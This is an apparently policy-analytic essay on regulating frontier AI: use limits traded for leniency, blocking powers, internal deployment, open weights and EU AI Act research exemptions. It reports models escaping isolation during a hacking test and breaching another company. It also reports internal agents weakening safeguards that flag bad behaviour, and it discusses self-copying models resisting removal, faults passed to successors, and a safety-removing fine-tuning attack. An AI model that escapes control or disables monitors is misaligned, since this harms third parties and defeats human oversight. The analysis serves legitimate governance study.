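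A government that can approve limits can also refuse them for bad reasons. ARI complains that the Trump administration already prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria", and Hashim reads Anthropic's draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. Under that draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The court would decide "without deference" to the department and would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order might do. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of not stopping the model.

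ARI would let the government act first. A senior official whose office the statute names could immediately halt training, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The two proposals differ mainly in who bears the risk while a court decides. For a model that is already escaping its controls, letting the government act first looks clearly better. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for such decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can remove contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still supports the blocking power as better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

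These safeguards mostly protect companies from harsh officials. The opposite risk is that an official will quietly approve a loose limit for a favoured company, which has no reason to sue. Publishing every approved limit with the reasons for it, and letting rivals and the public challenge it, would make such favours harder to hide.

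## Two views that reject the exchange

A regulator can approve and inspect a limit and still offer something in return for it. Two groups of critics would offer nothing, for opposite reasons. Some think a limit on customers doesn't reduce the worst of the danger, which is inside the company. Others think the limit itself does harm because it keeps useful tools from people who would use them well.

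### The danger inside the company

Kwon and Casper compare internal with external use and show that employees can have much deeper access to a model than customers do. Employees may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to the company's other systems. In some set-ups, one AI system decides which others to use, with little human supervision, and the combined system may behave in ways that none of its parts would alone.

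Internal models can also change more often than released ones. Customers want a product to behave consistently, so developers release it in fixed versions. Staff inside the company need that stability less and can keep retraining the model and connecting it to new systems, so a safety test from March may be out of date by May. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

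The best evidence for this view is an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls that isolated them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which nobody had told them to target. No customer was involved, so even the strictest customer list would not have prevented it.

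### AI that speeds up AI research

A company can also use its best model to build a better one. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and that a company may never release some of its models. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of public products, because a company's private choices determine which products will exist and how soon. Pistillo reports a fear that AI systems that play a growing part in designing their successors could set off a very fast rise in capabilities, which people could no longer understand or control. A limit on customers might make this more likely if the computing power they would have used goes to research instead.

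OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its researchers have come to rely on agents, programs in which a model works through a task over many steps. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without help completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded far more often at watching training runs for problems (79 per cent) than at writing the code that runs finished models for users (25 per cent). OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

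If agents do a share *p* of research work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research runs 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. That is about 1.85 times as fast at 46 per cent, ten times at 90 per cent and a hundred times at 99 per cent. Most of the gain comes once people do very little of the work, so a regulator who waits for a dramatic speed-up may have little time left to respond. The real speed-up at 46 per cent is probably well below 1.85, since people have to check what agents produce, experiments take computing time, and much research doesn't divide into four-hour tasks.

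Other evidence from 2026 suggests that full automation was still some way off. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gave an early answer of "No". AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests cover narrow tasks with results that are easy to check. In its two case studies, agents managed the engineering on their own but fell short on the open-ended research. This is compatible with OpenAI's figures, because watching a training run is a much better-defined job than choosing a worthwhile research question. Such findings also become outdated quickly, since OpenAI's main figure doubled in seven months.

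The case for regulating internal use doesn't depend on full automation, though. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher, asked a hypothetical question, would have given up 30 per cent of the team's computing power or 40 per cent of its staff to keep the agents. A company that values its agents this highly will be reluctant to switch them off at the first worrying sign. Such signs have already appeared. In October OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

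### Mirror bacteria

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues argued that nobody should make a mirror bacterium because it would be too dangerous for any laboratory. Many biological molecules can take left-handed or right-handed forms, which mirror each other like a pair of gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would reverse both.

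Immune systems recognise and break down invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might get past many of the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also struggle to attack it. It could still feed, because some nutrients have no handedness. A mirror bacterium that escaped and thrived could spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections in a wide range of species, and nobody would be able to remove it.

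Adamala and colleagues wanted funders to refuse support for work aimed at making mirror bacteria, with no exception for laboratories with excellent records. They did not think it would be enough to do the work in a very secure laboratory or to build in a weakness, such as a need for an artificial nutrient. People make mistakes, as the accident records of good laboratories show, and someone could remove the weakness on purpose. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, to continue.

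Scientists continued the discussion in 2025, at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. By then, much of the disagreement was about how early to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would help make mirror drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. The meetings could not forbid anything, so restraint depended on scientists and funders continuing to agree. It helped that Adamala and colleagues thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, and that no company was selling them.

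### Which AI work is comparable

The case against mirror bacteria depends on a single escape being enough to cause the harm, the organism spreading by itself, and nobody being able to undo the result. Most work on AI lacks at least one of these features.

If a thief steals the weights of a model that finds software flaws, the loss is permanent, but the damage still depends on someone running the model, and defenders can repair the flaws it finds. A stolen model that helps people design pathogens is a closer match, because human bodies are much harder to repair than software. Even so, the thief would need a laboratory, materials and skill.

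The July incident looks more like a biological escape, since the models got out without anyone stealing them. But OpenAI was able to investigate and tighten its controls, and the harm it describes is the kind that security teams can clean up. If a more capable model could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, pay for more of them and resist removal, nobody could be sure of having deleted every copy. Such a model seems the closest AI equivalent to a mirror bacterium.

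Automated research could also go wrong irreversibly, but more slowly. A model with a hidden fault might help train its successor, pass on the fault, and weaken the tests that would have revealed it. Each new model would give people another chance to notice, so a single failure would be fatal only if they had stopped checking.

A ban on AI work would also be harder to define than a ban on mirror bacteria, because a model's ability to escape permanently is a matter of degree and tests measure it imperfectly, whereas a cell either is a mirror cell or isn't. AI companies would also be giving up their main business, while mirror bacteria are a distant project. The parallel therefore supports a narrow prohibition, for example on letting a model start training its successor without human approval. Regulators should not relax the rules for that kind of work in return for any limit on use. For most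 other work on hazardous models, the comparison with mirror bacteria is too weak to rule out the exchange.

### Replies to the argument from internal danger

Supporters of the exchange can accept nearly all of this and still want to give credit for limits on customers. The argument from internal danger is very strong against a blanket exemption for internal use, but much weaker against a waiver that covers only the risks the limit removes, like the narrow one suggested for the invented company.

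They can also point out that the July incident happened during a safety test, a kind of dangerous work that protects people. That excuses the reduced safeguards but not the test's weak isolation.

A third reply is that companies can learn to confine their models better. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, after finding that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. A regulator could require such monitoring in exchange for leniency. But OpenAI strengthened its safeguards only after its models had broken into another company, and critics can fairly ask why a regulator should have trusted the earlier safeguards.

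### What restriction costs defenders and scientists

People who object to the limit itself often cite cybersecurity, where defenders have to use what suppliers allow them while attackers choose their own tools. A model that refuses to explain an attack doesn't help a security team prepare for it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

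In June 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in response to a US government order. On 14 June, more than a hundred security and technology executives, led by Alex Stamos and from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director asking them to lift the order. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), they said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. SC Media reports that they described such models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They also said that the jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) behind the order had only enabled secure code review, which GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi could also do.

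These two complaints are in some tension. If other models were about as good, defenders could have switched to them and lost little. They probably lost time more than any ability that other models lacked. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test defensive workflows, and that the restriction gave them less time to prepare. She also expected it to push people towards workarounds in "less transparent channels". The interruption was fairly brief, since Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

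Not everyone in the industry opposed restriction in principle. Josh Kamdjou, who founded the email security company Sublime Security, told Bloomberg Government that access to Mythos shouldn't necessarily be restricted yet, but that models might eventually be able to do more serious harm.

A second letter followed in August. Crellin (2026) reports in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* that more than 100 companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, amid concern about AI models that had escaped their test environments and breached several organisations. The text, in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warns of a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Some signatories restrict their own strongest models, so signing the letter does not necessarily mean they support open access, but it does show that they too think delay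 endangers defenders.

Scientists outside the companies also lose some of their ability to study models. With a copy of the weights, a researcher can look inside a model, alter it and repeat an experiment years later. Through an interface, the researcher sees only what the developer permits, and the developer may withdraw the model before anyone has checked the result. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an open letter that makes the related argument that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, let a broad community examine their behaviour, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. This is a serious objection to the exchange, because a regulator that rewards confinement would also reward developers for keeping these people out.

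### Who depends on whom

Restricting access also leaves much of the world dependent on a few suppliers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of only 39 countries with public cloud data centres, of which only 30 had specialised AI chips for hire. China and the United States together had nearly as many cloud regions with these chips as the rest of the world. Most governments cannot train a leading model, so they must either download one or send their data to a foreign company. A smaller open-weight model can run on an ordinary server and be adapted to local needs, and no foreign supplier can switch it off.

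Gomes also expects restriction to move risky use rather than prevent it. People who can't get a model through a supervised channel may turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips or providers in countries with looser rules, where nobody keeps a log. The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. One network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls, and in one survey 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using AI tools their employers had forbidden. But the smugglers were evading a ban on hardware, and the staff were using tools that were freely available elsewhere. Neither example shows how many people would try to get around a developer's restrictions on a model.

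### How far behind open models are

Confinement would still improve safety if nobody else could get a comparable model for years, but in some cases the gap has been only months. Gomes gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025 with the claim that it rivalled leading closed systems at a fraction of the cost, despite American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. OpenAI had previewed o1, its first reasoning model, only four months earlier. On particular tasks there may be hardly any gap. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June 2026, and by 14 June the security professionals had named Kimi in their letter as a free model that could do the disputed code review.

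Neither example gives a general figure. A free model can match a confined one at reviewing code and still be much worse at carrying out an attack. The lead could also be longer when a developer shows a model only to vetted defenders before its rivals have anything like it. Anthropic forecast that many other companies would catch up with Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Free models would take longer if those companies kept their weights private. Once a free model catches up, the cost of running it may not limit its use for long. According to a Stanford report cited by Gomes, the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

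The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Suppose that a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws in its first week, that software makers can repair 100 a month, and that an equally capable free model appears after seven months. Its users could then find the 300 remaining flaws. If the makers could repair 150 a month, they would finish just in time. A few months are rarely enough to develop and distribute a vaccine against a threat that nobody has yet identified, so a short delay weakens the case for confinement more when a model could help someone make a pathogen than when it can find software flaws.

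### Replies to the case for open access

The June letter opposed a government order that cut off nearly everyone, not a developer's decision to give vetted defenders access first. Defenders had been getting Mythos through such a programme. Vetting can also ease the problem of high refusal rates. In August, OpenAI offered approved defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps large security teams more than the only technician at a small hospital, who may not know about the programme.

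Supporters of openness sometimes answer that confined models are not much safer. Gomes points to an experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model that OpenAI kept on its own computers. Researchers removed the model's safety training through the company's fine-tuning service, using ten examples, for less than $0.20. That was a real weakness of structured access. But a developer that runs such a service can inspect the training examples, refuse them, or shut the service down. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights.

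Gomes does not defend unconditional openness either. The paper proposes building checks into chips to record or limit what people do with a model wherever they run it, under an international body with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips without such checks are already in use worldwide, so the proposal could not protect anyone soon. Gomes also accepts that monitored cloud services, with subsidies for those who can't afford them, would keep more activity where auditors could see it. This arrangement comes close to a use limit with public supervision, and it would answer much of the complaint about exclusion if poorer countries and independent scientists were among the first users.

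The strongest reply is that a developer can release a confined model later but cannot recall a published one. This is a good reason to wait when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, provided someone uses the time to find out. It does not justify keeping a model confined once freely available models can do the same things. A regulator that grants leniency in exchange for a limit on use could therefore set an expiry date, and renew the arrangement only if the developer can show that its model is still more dangerous than those anyone can download.

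## Whether promised restraint wins leniency, and whether the public gains

Whether a promise wins leniency and whether it benefits the public are separate questions. A promise could win leniency but leave the public less protected than under the stricter rule, or win nothing and still protect people for as long as the developer kept it. Economists and political scientists have studied both questions for decades, mostly in pollution regulation, because factories and inspectors leave long records. AI regulation is too new to have comparable records.

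### Restraint that forestalls a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) sets out the standard model of how firms pre-empt regulation through self-restraint. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The people harmed by the pollution then decide whether to campaign for a law. If they do, both sides lobby and the government settles on a rule. Campaigning takes money and effort, because people have to learn how the pollution affects them, organise, agree on a demand and compete with the industry's lobbyists. Firms can therefore prevent a campaign by cutting just enough pollution that campaigning no longer seems worthwhile.

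Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 30. The public would gain 70 overall, so if firms volunteer restraint worth 71, a campaign is no longer worthwhile and the law isn't passed. If campaigning cost 90, the public would gain only 10, and restraint worth 11 would be enough to prevent the law. Two industries that do the same harm can therefore avoid a law by offering very different amounts of restraint, depending on how hard it is for their opponents to organise.

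In both cases the public gains by 1 compared with fighting for the law. The gain is usually somewhat larger in the full model, because a new law would add to the restraint already in place, so a campaign would win more protection in total and the firms would have to offer more than that. Maxwell and colleagues show that firms and the public both gain from successful pre-emption, provided that lobbying by one side doesn't much change how well the other side's lobbying works.

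In the second case the public gains little. It gets protection worth 11 instead of 100, and counts as better off only because winning the law would have cost 90. Maxwell and colleagues also show that such lobbying contests produce weaker rules than would be best for society, and that self-regulation can be even further from the best level. A regulator that can already impose a rule needs no campaign, so it should refuse any offer worth much less than the rule.

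Making campaigns cheaper, for example by publishing information about the hazard, forces firms to offer more restraint. But if campaigning becomes very cheap, offering enough to prevent a campaign may cost firms more than fighting the law would, in which case they stop offering restraint at all. Maxwell and colleagues think both sides could then be worse off, so they doubt that governments should always subsidise consumer groups. They also favour letting firms coordinate their restraint, since each firm would otherwise prefer its rivals to pay for preventing the law. Because AI has few leading developers, they should find it easier than chemical firms to coordinate, but also easier to agree on weak limits.

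The model fits AI badly in one important respect: it assumes the restraint is binding. Its firms build cleaner equipment into their factories, or sell an environmental group the right to dictate how they produce. Maxwell and colleagues note that restraint that doesn't bind has no strategic effect. A developer can drop a promise much more easily than a factory can remove its equipment. Suppose the public accepts restraint worth 71, the campaign disbands, legislators move on, and starting again would now cost 60. A new campaign would leave the public with only 40, so the developer can cut its restraint to 41 without provoking one. The public then has less than the 70 it could have had by fighting at the start.

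The model also assumes that people can see how much restraint they get. They can judge a city's air quality, but they cannot see how carefully a developer vets its users or guards its weights. If they mistake restraint worth 20 for restraint worth 71, they will give up a campaign that was worth running.

Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017) models firms, activists and a regulator over time, and finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. If a rule would be worth 100 a year to the public, and restraint is worth only 20 a year but postpones the rule for two years, the public loses 160, minus whatever the government saves by not administering the rule. The loss could be much larger for AI if the hazard grows during the delay.

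There is reasonable evidence that the threat of a law makes firms restrain themselves. Maxwell and colleagues compared American states' releases of 17 toxic chemicals between 1987 and 1992, using membership of two conservation groups as a measure of the threat. After they adjusted for income, population and other differences, one more member per thousand residents was associated with releases about 5 per cent below the average per dollar of goods. But we can't tell from these figures whether the restraint prevented any laws, because that depends on how voters and officials respond to it.

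### Whether restraint changes minds

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voluntary action by companies weakens support for regulation, using experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Participants said how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks, before and after being told what companies might do voluntarily. Companies would make their containers from either 30 or 70 per cent recycled material, and either half or all of the companies in the industry would take part.

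Fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced support for stricter rules in all three groups, most strongly when every company joined. Malhotra (2019), summarising the research, reports simulations in which supporters of the strict rule had the advantage in 68 per cent of cases without self-regulation, 16 per cent when the whole industry adopted the weak programme, and 4 per cent when it adopted the strong one. The industry could therefore get most of the political benefit from a weak promise, as long as every company made it. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective", and suggests that outside auditors may need to tell the public what companies are actually doing.

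The experiments measured opinions about hypothetical programmes, and a legislature may not follow opinion closely. But some participants were people who make or demand rules, and the results support the Maxwell model's central assumption that restraint can reduce demand for a law even when the restraint is worth less than the law would be.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found a seemingly opposite effect. In two studies, announcements that companies were changing their practices could increase public support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political orientation. The findings probably differ because the two teams asked about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than what the companies had volunteered, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require everyone to adopt the same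 practice. When a company adopts cage-free eggs, people may conclude both that cage-free eggs should be required and that nothing more is needed.

If the same is true of AI, legislators could fairly easily turn a use limit that several developers have already accepted into law, but anything stricter would become harder to pass. A legislator who thinks the voluntary limit is about right should welcome it and quickly write it into statute, while one who thinks it is much too weak has reason to worry about how reassuring it looks. Broad participation is a particular concern, because a pledge signed by every large American developer would probably look like restraint by the whole industry, even if foreign companies kept publishing comparable model weights.

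### Public opinion on self-regulation of AI

Surveys from 2026 suggest that AI companies would have to persuade the American public to accept lighter regulation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely American voters that June. They preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 per cent, and required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 per cent. Support for government-led standards was only slightly higher among Democrats (67 per cent) than among Republicans (61 per cent). Only half of those aged 18 to 34 preferred required review.

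In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, so people had to weigh these together. They chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. They also preferred government to company control, but by only about a quarter as much.

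The overall preference for government control came from respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Respondents overall also had no clear preference when the proposals concerned AI at work. Those with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured government control more strongly than others. Such people are more likely to influence policy, so companies may find officials harder to convince than voters.

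The American poll's margins are much larger partly because respondents chose directly between two approaches, and support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent depending on the wording. The poll also used volunteers from online panels, weighted to resemble the electorate. Lundgren and Tallberg's smaller gap probably better reflects how much people care who is in charge when other things are also at stake. People seem to mostly want AI to be safe, and many might accept company control if they believed it would achieve that.

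Neither survey described a developer's restraint and then asked people again, as Malhotra and colleagues did for packaging. A large majority for government regulation is therefore weak evidence that restraint would fail to win leniency. Supporters of strict packaging rules were also ahead in most of the simulations until companies offered something.

### Lighter inspection for a clean record

A regulator can also reward restraint without giving up a law, by inspecting well-behaved firms less often. Winston Harrington modeled this practice in 1988 to explain why firms obeyed US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules much of the time, even though the agency rarely pursued the violations it saw and its fines were small compared with the cost of compliance.

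In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into a lenient group, with few inspections and low fines, and a strict group, with more inspections and higher fines. If inspectors catch a firm in the lenient group breaking the rules, they move it to the strict group. If they find a firm in the strict group obeying the rules, it has a chance of moving back. A firm in the strict group may therefore obey for that chance, even when the fine alone would not make obeying worthwhile.

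Cason and Gangadharan (2006) turned this into a laboratory game in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. Players in the lenient group faced a 20 per cent chance of inspection and a fine of 50 if inspectors found a violation. In the strict group the chance was 50 per cent and the fine 300, so a violation there cost 150 on average. After each round, the game had a 10 per cent chance of ending.

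A promise of leniency has to be realistic to have any effect. Suppose that obeying the rules costs a firm 200 a round. A firm in the strict group that always cheats saves 50 a round on average but never leaves the group, so cheating costs it 1,500 over the ten rounds it can expect to play. If an inspected firm that is obeying has a 90 per cent chance of returning to the lenient group, the firm can lower its expected cost to about 877 by obeying until it returns and cheating whenever it is in the lenient group. If the chance of returning is only 10 per cent, the same plan costs about 1,737, and the firm does better to cheat all the time.

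The firm cheats in the lenient group because a violation there brings only 10 in expected fines and a 20 per cent chance of demotion. With the 90 per cent chance of return, it would spend about 69 per cent of its time there in the long run and obey the rules in only about three rounds out of ten. That is still better than under the fine alone, which would never have made it obey, but the firms breaking the rules are the ones treated leniently.

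The 114 students who played the game roughly followed this pattern. When obeying cost 200 and the chance of return was 90 per cent, students broke the rules 89 per cent of the time in the lenient group and 37 per cent in the strict one. When the chance of return fell to 10 per cent, violations in the strict group rose to 49 per cent. The students responded more gradually than the model predicts, and they broke the rules in about one decision in six even when obeying cost only 7. Companies have compliance staff and more at stake, so the direction of these results is more informative than the percentages.

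Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's result may not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know what compliance costs them. This problem applies to AI developers, because outsiders can only guess what a delay or a tighter access list costs a company. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation of the EPA's behaviour, in which the agency tolerates violations in some contexts to get more compliance in others. A regulator could similarly overlook a developer's late paperwork if the developer guarded its weights well, which seems a good bargain as long as the regulator overlooks only the less important duties.

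For AI, Harrington's model supports leniency that a developer earns by passing inspections and loses by failing one, but gives much less support to leniency granted in return for a promise. Even earned leniency may be riskier for hazardous AI models than for pollution. A regulator can tolerate some cheating in the lenient group if each violation adds a little pollution, but a single theft of model weights may be impossible to reverse. A developer with an excellent inspection history could reasonably face fewer checks on its record-keeping, while inspectors continued to test its security as often as anyone else's.

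### What inspectors did in practice

The EPA's 33/50 programme is the best-known test of whether inspectors reward companies that volunteer. In 1991 the agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. It offered favourable publicity and a little technical help, and did not penalise companies for refusing or for missing the targets. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found that companies that joined later faced fewer inspections. Joining therefore won them some leniency, although the agency had not offered this as a reward.

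They also found that joining was associated with lower pollution. Maxwell and colleagues report that releases of the programme's 17 chemicals fell by 42 per cent between 1991 and 1994, while releases of the other chemicals that companies had to report fell by 22 per cent. The programme should not get credit for the whole difference. Companies may have volunteered because they already planned to cut their releases, and critics accused the EPA of overstating its results. The programme may also have worked partly through the implied threat of a law if it failed.

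Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied firms that had reported their own violations to the EPA under a policy that reduced the penalties for doing so. Regulators inspected these firms less often. The firms then improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance, so the lighter treatment appears to have been justified. The environmental improvement is the stronger evidence, because recorded compliance can improve just because less frequent inspections find fewer violations.

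The two studies provide the strongest evidence that restraint can win leniency without harming the public. But in both cases the regulator could get information that it usually lacks about AI developers. American companies had to report their releases of hundreds of chemicals each year whether or not they joined 33/50, so anyone could compare the volunteers with the rest. The firms in Toffel and Short's study had admitted to breaking the law, which is riskier than promising to behave well and therefore better evidence of good faith. A use limit announced in a press release gives the regulator much less information. The closest equivalent to these arrangements for AI would be to require all developers to report incidents and to reduce penalties for those that report and repair their own failures.

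### Developers in a race

AI developers may gain the whole market if carelessness makes them faster, whereas polluting firms usually gain only a little by being less careful than their rivals. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers competing for a large prize. A developer that skips safety precautions saves money and works *s* times as fast, but runs a risk *r* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers that finish together share the prize.

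If *s* is 1.5 and the prize is 100, two careful developers earn 50 each in the time a careful race takes, ignoring the much smaller costs and earnings along the way. Two careless ones get through one and a half races in that time, so each earns 75 × (1 − *r*). Both do better by being careful if *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33 per cent.

But a careless developer beats a careful one to the prize, earning 150 × (1 − *r*) while its rival gets nothing. Developers in the model tend to copy whoever is doing better. If they are equally likely to meet careful and careless rivals, then over one encounter with each, a careful developer earns 50 in total and a careless one earns (150 + 75) × (1 − *r*). Care therefore spreads without outside help only if *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, developers would be better off if they were all careful, but carelessness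 spreads instead. At a risk of 50 per cent, for example, two careful developers earn 50 each and two careless ones earn 37.5 each, but a developer that abandons its precautions while its rival keeps them earns 75.

In the model, speed is the better choice when the risk is below 33 per cent, and a regulator that punished every shortcut would leave the developers worse off. Early in a technology's life, the regulator may not know whether the risk is 20 or 50 per cent. Han and colleagues therefore propose a voluntary pledge, which takes effect only if both developers sign. If a signatory then skips precautions, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down as a penalty. A rival that imposes the penalty also slows itself. A developer that refuses to sign faces no penalty, but developers willing to sign will not take precautions when competing against it.

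In the simulations, a penalty of 1 cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful developer. When the risk is low, most developers refuse the pledge and race. When it is in the lower part of the range from 33 to 78 per cent, the most successful developers sign, keep their word and punish cheats. At higher risks, most are careful without signing. The pledge gets more developers to take precautions where they are needed, without stopping the race where speed is better in the model. It works less well when punishing a cheat sets the rival back a lot, because some developers then sign and cheat anyway. An unenforced promise would be weaker still, and AI laboratories have revised their voluntary commitments before.

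This supports making promises punishable, but it is almost the reverse of trading promises for lighter regulation. A developer that signs gets no leniency from a regulator and risks a penalty that others do not face. In return, its rival has to be careful too. For a company that would like to slow down but is afraid of losing, that may be a better incentive than an exemption.

The largest omission is harm to outsiders. In the model, a disaster wipes out only the careless developer's own gains. Suppose it also does outsiders harm worth five times the prize, or 500. Each careless race then has a chance *r* of losing 600 in total, and care becomes better for society once 1.5 × (100 − 600*r*) is below 100. That happens at a risk of about 6 per cent, instead of 33 per cent. Developers don't bear the extra loss, so they still wouldn't take precautions on their own until the risk reached 78 per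 cent.

Between 6 and 33 per cent, letting developers refuse the pledge would now do harm. Both developers would refuse, race, and earn more than if they had been careful, but outsiders would lose more than the developers gained. Han and colleagues' argument for letting developers opt out therefore works only if the people who take the risk also suffer most of the damage, which is rarely true for a hazardous model. A regulator could still use pledges backed by penalties to get more care than the law requires, but it would need a compulsory minimum for developers that decline to sign.

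## Where the law draws the line between research and use

The European Union, California and New York have already set some compulsory minimums in laws on the most capable AI models, and each has lighter requirements for a model that its developer keeps for its own staff or for research. European law exempts some research altogether, while the American states mostly let developers report in private what they would otherwise have to publish. Developers get most of this relief without promising anything, because it depends on what they do with the model. They are usually the first to decide how the law classifies that activity.

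### Research under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it reaches the market or enters service. This covers the ordinary work of building a model, and it ends when someone starts to use the result. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. This exemption can last much longer because it still applies while researchers are using the model or system.

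A developer doesn't have to apply for either exemption, tell anyone it is relying on one, or keep the model secure. Article 2(6) therefore fully exempts a model on the basis of its purpose, without any check that the developer keeps to that purpose.

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reads Article 2(6) narrowly. On this reading, the exemption covers a model only if the developer built it specifically for science and uses it for nothing else. "Product-oriented" research does not qualify, though Recital 25 exempts it until the resulting system enters service.

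The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a definition from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up a production process counts as product research. In AI, scientific research would include work on "model organisms", such as the deceptive models that safety researchers train to test their methods. Using the company's chips more efficiently would be product research.

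Pistillo accepts that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is plainly scientific and also enormous. Purpose can be unclear too, for example when a research system discovers a better way to train models and the company adopts it for its next product. This matters because Article 2(6) also exempts a system's outputs. Kwon and Casper think using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify for the exemption. That seems right, since a company that runs a system hoping for discoveries it can use in its products can hardly call its purpose solely scientific.

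Unlike the AI Act, REACH also requires scientific research to take place under "controlled conditions", meaning that the laboratory has measures to limit people's exposure to the substance. Pistillo suggests that this may be why scientific research gets lighter rules. If the European Commission read the same condition into Article 2(6), developers would have to confine a research model to keep its exemption.

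### Whether a company's own use counts

Under Article 3(11) of the EU AI Act, "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo argues that a developer does this when it gives an AI system to its own staff in the EU, so the Act applies even if no customer sees the system. The Act can also apply when a system's output is used in the EU. An American developer might be covered if its Dublin office used code that an internal system had written in California. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) concludes that Article 2(6) "does not exempt internal deployment as a whole".

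The main argument against this reading is that the Act treats models and systems differently. A system is a model plus the interface, tools and permissions that let it do work. The Act covers systems once they enter service, but general-purpose models only once a developer places them on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) even excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

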